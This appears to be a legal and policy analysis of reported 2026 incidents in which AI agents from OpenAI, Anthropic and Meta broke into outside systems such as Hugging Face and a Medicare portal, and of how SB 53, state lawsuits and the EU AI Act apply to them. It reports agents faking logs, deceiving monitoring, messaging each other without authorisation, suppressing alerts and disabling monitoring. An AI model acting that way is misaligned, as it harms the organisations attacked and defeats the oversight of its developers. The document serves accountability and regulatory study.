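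OpenAI could reply that hacking involves deception, so models told to hack in a test will also deceive. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the evaluation prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and that it had turned off the filters that normally block such behaviour. This argument is reasonable for deception directed at the test's intended target, but weak for deception directed at OpenAI's own monitoring, which was not part of the test. It also doesn't explain the first unauthorised messages between agents, which OpenAI dates to training runs in May, not evaluations, although leaving a message for another agent is not clearly deceptive.

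The state's best argument rests on the requirement of increased catastrophic risk. The deception must demonstrate a materially greater risk of a catastrophe but need not cause one, so the modest losses at Hugging Face do not settle the question. OpenAI's own statements support reporting. It called the breach a "warning shot" for the world, and its technical report describes the agents' abilities as a critical shift in the security landscape. However, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI also found that models could become more than 100 times less inclined to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Breaking into dozens of servers at one software company also falls far short of a billion-dollar disaster. The act provides no baseline for measuring an increase in risk.

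A duty to report was therefore arguable, though far from certain. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told a hearing of two California Assembly committees on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true of the act as a whole, but neither statement identifies which condition the breach failed to meet.

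Snow's conclusion is also weaker as a ruling on deception because he spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings. Cal OES may have learned about the faked logs privately before then, and the spokesperson's later statement shows no change of position. But the public record contains no explanation of how the agency applied the deception clause to that evidence.

### Who decides that an incident has happened

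Under SB 53, the company first decides whether an incident qualifies for reporting. The reporting form must ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company that concludes an incident does not qualify files nothing, so it never has to give the state its reasons. The state, which is the forum in Bovens's terms, then has no explanation to question.

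Members of the public, as well as developers, can file confidential reports through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But the act only requires Cal OES to review the developers' reports, and outsiders seldom know enough to file one. Hugging Face, for example, could have described the damage to its own systems, but had no way of knowing what OpenAI's staff had seen in May.

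The act also does not define "discovering", which starts the 15-day deadline, so it is unclear whether a company discovers an incident when one team sees the evidence or only when its leaders understand it. If the breach had been reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August. If the alert of 27 June had counted as the discovery of a reportable incident, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion. If the discovery had been on 26 May, the report would have been due by 10 June, a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. The earlier events were less serious, however, and probably were not reportable.

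Those earlier events were near misses that might have warned a regulator in time to intervene before anyone outside the company was harmed. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires companies to report near misses, according to research by Gomez and colleagues cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The same research found that neither law has a way to combine related incidents that individually fall below the threshold. OpenAI's alerts in May, June and July would have counted as separate small events, even though together they showed agents becoming steadily harder to contain.

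Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark reflects the law's design more than any evidence of a breach. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. Only the legislature can change the act's definitions, so such an update would take another bill.

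### What OpenAI told governments

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach, according to KQED. The reported statement does not name the authorities or give the date or level of detail of those communications. OpenAI's public announcement mentions notices to Hugging Face, the software vendor and the owners of other services whose accounts the agents had used, but no notice to a government. This omission is weak evidence that OpenAI did not notify one, because companies often keep contacts with the police confidential.

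It is not public whether OpenAI filed a voluntary report with Cal OES, because the act exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Separately, OpenAI may have had to report the breach to the agency in its regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. On 28 July OpenAI said it would review the breach with its safety committees under its Preparedness Framework. If that review included an assessment of this risk, OpenAI owed the state a summary. Reporting this way would be slow and confidential, and it would depend on OpenAI having assessed the risk.

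The clearest evidence that the companies notified any government comes from Reuters, which reported on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the European Commission on their incidents (Foo, 2026). A fuller version of the report, carried by Euronext, quotes a senior official as saying that the companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public".

If this claim is right, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of learning that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face had made the intrusion public on 16 July, so the official must have meant OpenAI's part in it. OpenAI learned of its part on 20 July and announced it the next day. OpenAI's chronology does not contradict the claim, but it records a notice to Hugging Face on 20 July and none to the Commission. The claim therefore rests on one unnamed official. Commission officials are a good source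 because the Commission received the notices, but it also had an interest in appearing well informed two days before its new powers under the AI Act took effect.

The official described the contacts as bilateral and left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally". The AI Act has its own duty to report serious incidents, but the official did not say that the companies had been required to inform the Commission.

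### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. The case was discussed at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October.

OpenAI therefore told the government 84 days after the event, though for most of that time it did not know about the access. It discovered the access in August, so it waited between 10 and 40 days to report it, depending on the exact date. Under a 15-day rule like California's, notice on 10 September would have been in time only if OpenAI had discovered the access on or after 26 August.

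Australian law places notification duties mainly on the organisation that suffers a breach. Under the Privacy Act 1988, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if someone accesses it without authorisation and serious harm is likely. An organisation that suspects such a breach generally has 30 days to assess it. If the Medicare files contained personal information, which is not established, these duties fell on the government body that held them. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 similarly requires the operators of listed assets to report cyber incidents affecting those assets.

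Neither statute requires an intruder to report its own intrusion, so the notice of 10 September looks voluntary under both. OpenAI could have had a duty to report under the Privacy Act if its agents had copied personal information to its own servers and an unauthorised person had then obtained it there, but that would have been a separate breach. The lack of a duty under these statutes does not make the delay acceptable, because a duty placed on the victim works only if the victim knows what has happened. If Medicare's operators had not noticed the access themselves, they could not begin to assess it or warn anyone affected until OpenAI told them.

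Other jurisdictions have the same gap in their law as Australia. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions in which no frontier developer has its headquarters, including the European Union. They found that reporting duties mostly arise under older laws written for other purposes. Binding duties tend to apply to the organisations that buy or use AI systems, and seldom to the companies that build the models. The older laws were written on the assumption that an intruder is a criminal who will not report anything, and they make no provision for an intruder that is a large company with a legal department and a complete record of what its agents did.

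### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed its own breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. *AI Briefing*, a newsletter from the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that Anthropic first reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the tests went back to April and that Anthropic had configured them wrongly. Some of the victims may therefore have waited more than three months to learn whose software had been in their systems.

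In late July, KQED listed Meta and Google among the developers that had revealed no such event, but warned that silence did not mean nothing had happened. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports, however, that Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI's. According to Mission Local, Meta's systems had also gained unauthorised access to the live systems of outside organisations.

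| Developer and event | Discovery | Notice to victims | Notice to governments | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, connection made on 20 July | 20 July | European Commission, before publication according to an official; other authorities, dates unknown | 21 July |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal, 18 June | August, day unknown | 10 September | Australia, 10 September | By the hearing of 6 October |
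| Anthropic: three organisations, from April | During a review of its records, date unknown | Not established | European Commission, before publication according to an official; others not established | 30 July |
| Meta: outside organisations' systems, dates unknown | Not established | Not established | Not established | Within days of OpenAI's announcement |
| Google: nothing disclosed by late July | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

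The most important gap in the table is in the notices to victims. A victim that knows about an intrusion can change its passwords, look for further damage and warn its customers, while a government can do little to repair the victim's computers.

The missing entries for Google don't show that its containment is better, since a developer that reports no cases may have looked less carefully. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Some of those cases may have been minor, and the institute's tests may not resemble Google's, but the results suggest that careful testing uncovers such behaviour.

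### Which disclosures the law compelled

As California reads SB 53, the act did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach as an incident. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. OpenAI chose to inform the public, publish a technical report and let outside researchers in, and Anthropic chose to search its own records and publish the result. The notices to the Commission may have been compulsory, depending on how the AI Act's duty to report incidents applies to models under test. Hugging Face, as the victim, may have had to disclose the breach under a separate California law on data breaches at hacked companies, depending on what information the agents took.

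SB 53 still partly bound the companies when they chose to disclose. The act did not require OpenAI to say anything about the breach, but its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk partly governed what the company could say.

OpenAI's voluntary announcement of 21 July is weak evidence that it respects the law. When OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. Hugging Face might well have traced the attack to OpenAI within days, so a company thinking only of its reputation would also have wanted to announce the news first.

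The technical report is better evidence. In it, OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen warning signs in May and had let a test continue on 27 June. Only OpenAI knew these facts, and publishing them gave critics and litigants material to use against it. However, the company controlled the disclosure and kept the question of its own failures out of the independent review. According to Mission Local, Reuters in September connected OpenAI with a May incident in which agents had taken over a German website. OpenAI had not made that incident public, though it may not have discovered it. California's November lawsuit alleges 80 incidents in all.

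Anthropic's disclosure looks stronger on the same test, provided that none of the three organisations had already traced the intrusion to Anthropic. The company searched for evidence against itself, but only after OpenAI's announcement had made such breaches a public concern. By then, a concealed incident was more likely to be discovered and would have been more embarrassing if it was.

Relying on such choices can leave gaps in the state's own reporting. The annual report that Cal OES must produce from 2027 will cover only the critical safety incidents that the agency has reviewed. The breaches of 2026 will not be in it unless a developer or a member of the public has reported them as such. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that by August OpenAI itself had asked the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards".

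## The state lawsuits against OpenAI

California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but the state could still use older, broader laws. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach and how the company tests its models. Florida had sued in June over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users. Press accounts up to 23 November report no ruling on California's claims.

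### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. It also lists 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may add later. It does not name any executive.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, but removed the safeguards that its public products have and ran the models in a test environment with exploitable flaws. He says the company assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests, while its staff ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted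 summary, reports the state's claim that about 700 agents carried out some 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in roughly two and a half days.

The state also describes other targets, including code databases, informational websites, foreign government databases with health information, and OpenAI's own infrastructure. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that nobody has independently confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor.

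Much of the factual record is undisputed because OpenAI published it or handed it over. The parties disagree about whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI announced it in July as "unprecedented". Even the victim's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS that it had felt "very weird and unprecedented". But an unprecedented attack can still be foreseeable to a company that has watched its agents misbehave for weeks. OpenAI's internal alerts in May, June and early July are the state's best evidence that this attack was foreseeable.

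### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

To win under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to prove only that a practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. It does not have to show that OpenAI meant to break the law or that a customer lost money, though a private claimant would have to show a loss. A judge decides the claim without a jury.

- **Unlawful.** The state has to identify another law and prove that OpenAI broke it. Since Bonta alleges that agents entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, California's computer-crime statute is an obvious candidate. But its main offences require a person to act "knowingly", and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The state would have to argue that OpenAI knew enough about its agents' habits to count as knowing what they did.
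- **Unfair.** California courts have used several tests of unfairness. Under a common one, the judge weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. OpenAI can argue that testing a model with its safeguards off is how a developer learns how dangerous the model is. The state can reply that such a test is just as useful in an environment that actually isolates the model.
- **Fraudulent.** The state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It does not need a witness who believed them.

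Another obstacle to the unfairness claim is *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which California's Supreme Court held that judges may not condemn as unfair what the legislature has permitted. OpenAI could argue that legislators debated safety duties for frontier developers in 2024 and 2025 and deliberately chose modest ones in SB 53. The argument is reasonable but probably fails, because the court also distinguished permitting conduct from merely not banning it, and SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact.

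The fraud claim looks strongest because the state can largely prove it from documents, by comparing what OpenAI told the public with the monitoring it ran. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI has two good answers. First, a general assurance that safety comes first is too vague for a court to call false, so the state needs specific statements about monitoring and isolation. Second, OpenAI disclosed in February, in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, that it reviewed that model's internal actions only after they happened, so anyone who read the card knew that oversight of at least that model was not constant.

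OpenAI might also argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of how its maker isolates internal tests, but *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) weakens this defence. In that case, California's Supreme Court let a claimant sue under the same law over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though those statements were not about the shoes themselves.

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the outcome depends on how the judge counts:

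- 80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000
- 17,600 actions × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $88 million

The smaller sum is less than the daily cost of OpenAI's search of its own records for further incidents, which the company put at over $500,000, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). Judges have discretion over how to count violations, and for deceptive statements they may count each communication. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 a violation.

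California also seeks disgorgement, an order to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to determine because OpenAI never released one of the two models involved in the breach, and poor isolation mainly saves a company time and staff.

### Is unsafe testing a public nuisance?

Public nuisance began as a remedy for problems like blocked roads and foul smoke. In California, the state must prove that the defendant caused or helped cause a condition that interferes with a right common to the public. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and must affect a community or a considerable number of people at once. If the state succeeds, the judge can order the defendant to abate, or remove, the nuisance.

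California courts have applied the idea broadly. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous, and made them pay towards removing it from older houses. Bonta's claim is similar: he alleges that OpenAI knowingly created a hazard and that other people bear the cost of protecting themselves from it.

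Causation is easier to prove here than in most nuisance cases against manufacturers, because OpenAI's own agents, running on OpenAI's computers, did the damage without any intervening choice by someone else. Harm is harder to prove, because the published accounts of the Hugging Face breach describe modest losses and no injury, whereas lead poisons children. A wrong against a single company such as Hugging Face is also normally a private matter.

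The state answers that any computer connected to the internet could be next. OpenAI's own figures give this some support. Infobae reports that by the end of September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. But a judge could still decide that unauthorised activity on many separate private systems does not interfere with a right belonging to the public as a whole.

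Abatement also requires that there be a problem left to remove, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July. The state has evidence that a problem remains. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the company reported in early October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cites that disclosure in the complaint.

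Some courts distrust nuisance claims this broad because they can make one judge the regulator of an entire industry. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson partly for that reason. The decision does not bind California's courts, but OpenAI's lawyers will probably make the same argument.

### The place of SB 53 in the case

On the complaint's title page, the state bases its case on the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section that lets public officials abate a nuisance, and does not cite SB 53. It seeks the Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 penalty, not the $1 million that SB 53 allows. SB 53 could still matter, because the state can use a breach of almost any other law to prove that a practice was unlawful.

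SB 53's wording plausibly explains this choice. A claim that OpenAI departed from its safety framework would again raise the questions left unsettled in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex about whether the Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's framework under the act and what its sentences mean. A claim that OpenAI made a false statement would have to concern either catastrophic risk or how OpenAI implements and follows its framework, and it would fail if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exception. Under that law, the state can treat the framework's sentences as public assurances, whatever their status under SB 53, and OpenAI's sincerity would affect the size of the penalty but not whether it broke the law.

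If this was Bonta's reasoning, SB 53, the statute written for frontier AI, was the less useful one in the first state suit over what AI agents did to outsiders. The choice may also have been tactical. SB 53 hasn't been tested in court, so relying on it would give OpenAI more to contest. The state can also ask to add claims later.

### How OpenAI answered the state's questions

The other states moved before California did. An Iowa-led coalition of fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, and Alabama, one of its members, announced its own subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta's formal investigation became public in early September. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026),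 a summary of a Politico report, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

California served its investigative subpoena on 30 September, although some press accounts place it in October. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), issued on 1 October, refers to a subpoena served "yesterday". The lawsuit followed 47 days later. In the complaint, Bonta refers to "subpoenas", so there was probably at least one more.

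His office alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It says the company provided only public material and redacted copies of "a few dozen" messages it had sent to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. If those messages were notices to affected organisations, the state received only some of the notices, since OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations.

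OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI was more transparent than the law required in publishing its technical findings. But this does not answer the allegation, because a subpoena would let the investigator choose the questions instead of leaving the company to decide what to report.

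OpenAI's response may have been incomplete for innocent reasons. According to Infobae, the company was searching about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data and expected the work to take months. The redactions may protect victims or conceal unrepaired flaws. However, the size of the search cannot excuse withholding details of incidents that OpenAI had already identified, which are the ones the state says it asked about. The complaint also shows that OpenAI did not refuse to talk altogether, since it gave the state the damaging figure of more than 80.

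No judge has decided who is right. California's attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the investigative subpoena, and OpenAI would then have had to justify its redactions to a judge. Suing achieves something similar, because both sides can now demand documents and sworn testimony under the court's supervision. How OpenAI responds to those demands will be better evidence of its attitude to investigators than either side's statements to the press.

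Pusateri also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a fair description of the lawsuit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts and California did not sue them with OpenAI. But in September Bonta said his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

The scale of the known incidents may also justify starting with OpenAI. Anthropic found in its July review that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. OpenAI's count of more than 100 organisations covers any unauthorised activity, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is large. Similar conduct by competitors would not make OpenAI innocent.

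California had a financial reason not to sue OpenAI. The L.A. Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta had also negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring the year before. His decision to sue suggests that a state can hold a company to account even when the state's budget depends on that company's success.

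OpenAI has 30 days to respond after the state serves the complaint, so its formal answer was not due before mid-December. In the latest news of the case, Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

### Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026, six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. PPC Land (2026) reports that the defendants are five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that the state seeks damages, disgorgement, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that the defendants marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety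 warnings.

Four of the suit's ten counts allege deceptive or unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Two more rest on product liability and two on negligence, and the last two allege public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. The product liability counts could matter most to the rest of the industry. The maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the maker took reasonable care, while a service provider is usually liable only for carelessness. Florida therefore wants the court to treat ChatGPT as a product. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls this approach unusual and a possible precedent.

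Florida can identify people who were harmed, but proving that OpenAI's chatbot caused the harm is difficult because a person's own decisions usually come between a chatbot's answer and an act of violence. California can show exactly what OpenAI's agents did, but it can identify much less harm.

Uthmeier accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct" and wants him to be personally liable. Florida has to show that Altman took part directly in the company's wrongs, for example by approving a claim he knew was false or by overriding a specific warning, because running a company does not make someone liable for what it does. In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), a Florida appeal court applied this requirement to the state's deceptive-practices statute. To win a penalty, the state must also show that Altman knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Evidence that he knew chatbots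 could do harm in general would prove very little.

The state must also show that a Florida court has power over an executive who works in California. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Doe v. Thompson* (1993) that an executive's work outside the state for a company does not by itself create that power, but it left room for cases of fraud or other intentional misconduct. Florida therefore needs to prove deliberate wrongdoing for this purpose too.

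Personal liability would change Becker's calculation, because shareholders bear most of a fine on a company, while the executives who took the risk may lose nothing. A penalty on Altman would fall on the person who made the decision, unless OpenAI reimbursed him, which corporate law often allows for executives who acted in good faith. But executives who fear personal liability may avoid putting warnings in writing or asking for them.

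Florida has since addressed frontier development as well, by joining the coalition's August letter. According to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the letter told OpenAI to stop all tests of the kind that led to the hacking until it could show it would run them in a controlled and responsible way. The states would need a court order to enforce that demand, because a letter is not legally binding.

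Other states have brought cases like Florida's. By mid-November at least eight states, possibly including Florida, were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others, and preys on teenagers while pretending to be compassionate. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The Canadian province of British Columbia is also suing, alleging that OpenAI did not tell anyone about a school attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. The Associated Press mentions no judgment or settlement in the American cases.

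### General law as a substitute for AI-specific duties

General law covers AI agents even if nobody foresaw them when it was written. SB 53 requires a loss of control to be reported only if it kills or injures someone, but the Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold, and no minimum for computing power or revenue. States without a law like SB 53 can also use general law. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office says the coalition thinks OpenAI may have broken ordinary consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes.

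Lawsuits can also force a company to explain incidents that it never had to report under SB 53, because its employees can face questions under oath. OpenAI could avoid this questioning by settling early.

Bonta sued four months after the attack, which is quick for a case of this kind, but a trial and appeals could take years. The lead-paint litigation began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner if the state shows that it is likely to win, but may hesitate to redesign an AI laboratory's safety procedures before hearing the evidence.

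General law also gives companies little guidance in advance. An engineer cannot work out from words such as "unfair" and "unreasonable" how well to isolate a test or when to stop one. A company can misjudge what the law requires in good faith, or deliberately exploit the doubt. If California won, a detailed order would remove some of this uncertainty by giving other developers a standard to compare themselves with. The order would bind only OpenAI, though, and the state would have to bring a separate case against any other developer that ignored it.

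## The European Union's first enforcement steps

The European Commission can demand documents from an AI company directly, fine it for refusing, and take its model off the market, whereas California's attorney general has to go through the courts to force OpenAI to explain what its agents did. The Commission gained these powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, a year after the underlying duties took effect, and used the first of them later that month.

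### Duties for all models and for the most capable

Under the EU AI Act, a model is general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks and other companies can build it into their products. Article 53 requires a company that provides such a model in the EU to keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models only have to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, as Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*.

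Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", whether open or closed. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The provider must also protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks.

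The Act defines a serious incident as an event that leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is broader than SB 53's, but the Hugging Face breach might still not meet it because the known losses were modest.

The Act requires these reports "without undue delay" and leaves the exact deadlines to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote to help companies show that they comply. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company must normally send a first report within a set time after learning that its model was involved:

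- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so if the five-day limit applied, the company had until 25 July to report it. An unnamed official told Reuters that the Commission heard about the breach before the public did. If that is correct, OpenAI met the deadline.

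### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The company called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "an over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code would hold back new technology and that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI", as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

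Companies that refuse the Code are still bound by the Act. Meta owes the same duties as OpenAI, and xAI still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, but Meta and xAI have to prove compliance in some other way. In practice, refusing brings closer supervision. Under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories should expect to receive more requests for information and to provide more detail, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signatories also expected smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

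Meta's refusal to sign does not show that it ignores the law, because signing is an optional way of proving compliance. Refusing publicly is closer to contesting a rule than to evading one. Whether Meta treats the Act as binding depends on how it meets the Act's duties, and little about that is public. Signing is equally weak evidence that a company accepts the law, because one that cared only about penalties would also want the fewer requests and lower fines that signing can bring.

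### From a request to a fine

The Commission publishes the Act article by article, and *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* contain most of its powers over model providers. They form a rough ladder:

1. Request for information. The Commission may ask for a provider's documentation and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It has to state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for wrong or incomplete answers.
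2. Evaluation of the model. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office may test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 experts.
3. Corrective measures. The Commission may tell a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.
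4. Restriction of the market. The Commission may order a provider to limit the supply of a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
5. Fine. The ceiling is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The AI Office prefers to start with informal compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. But the Commission does not have to escalate step by step. In an emergency, it can provisionally block a model's release before it opens proceedings for a fine, if it sees an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

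That emergency power comes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which also makes evaluations more intrusive than the Act's wording suggests. Evaluators may ask for a model's weights and every level of access the company's own employees have. The European Commission may also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. Otherwise, the company might learn from the logs which tests to prepare for.

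The regulation also gives companies procedural protections. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, and may see the documents they are based on. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, but every formal step it takes restarts that period, up to a total of ten years in most cases.

Anthropic's reported revenue shows how large a fine could be. Reuters put it above $65 billion a year at the end of July, which gives the following illustration:

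- $65 billion × 3% = $1.95 billion
- 365 days × 3% = about 11 days of revenue

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about eight minutes of the same revenue. The AI Act bases its ceiling on turnover from the previous financial year, so the real ceiling in 2026 would be lower. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the ceiling above €9 billion.

By Becker's arithmetic, a company that weighed only costs and expected fines would not accept a one-day delay costing about $1.8 million to avoid a penalty under SB 53. It would accept the delay to avoid a $1.95 billion EU fine, even if the chance of getting caught were only about one in a thousand. But that fine is the maximum, and the Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of a breach, so the fine for a brief lapse would probably be far smaller.

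### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq, which carries commentary by law firms, describes two sets. The first concerned the safety and security of models, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The recipients, which the Commission has not named, included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. The Commission asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law.

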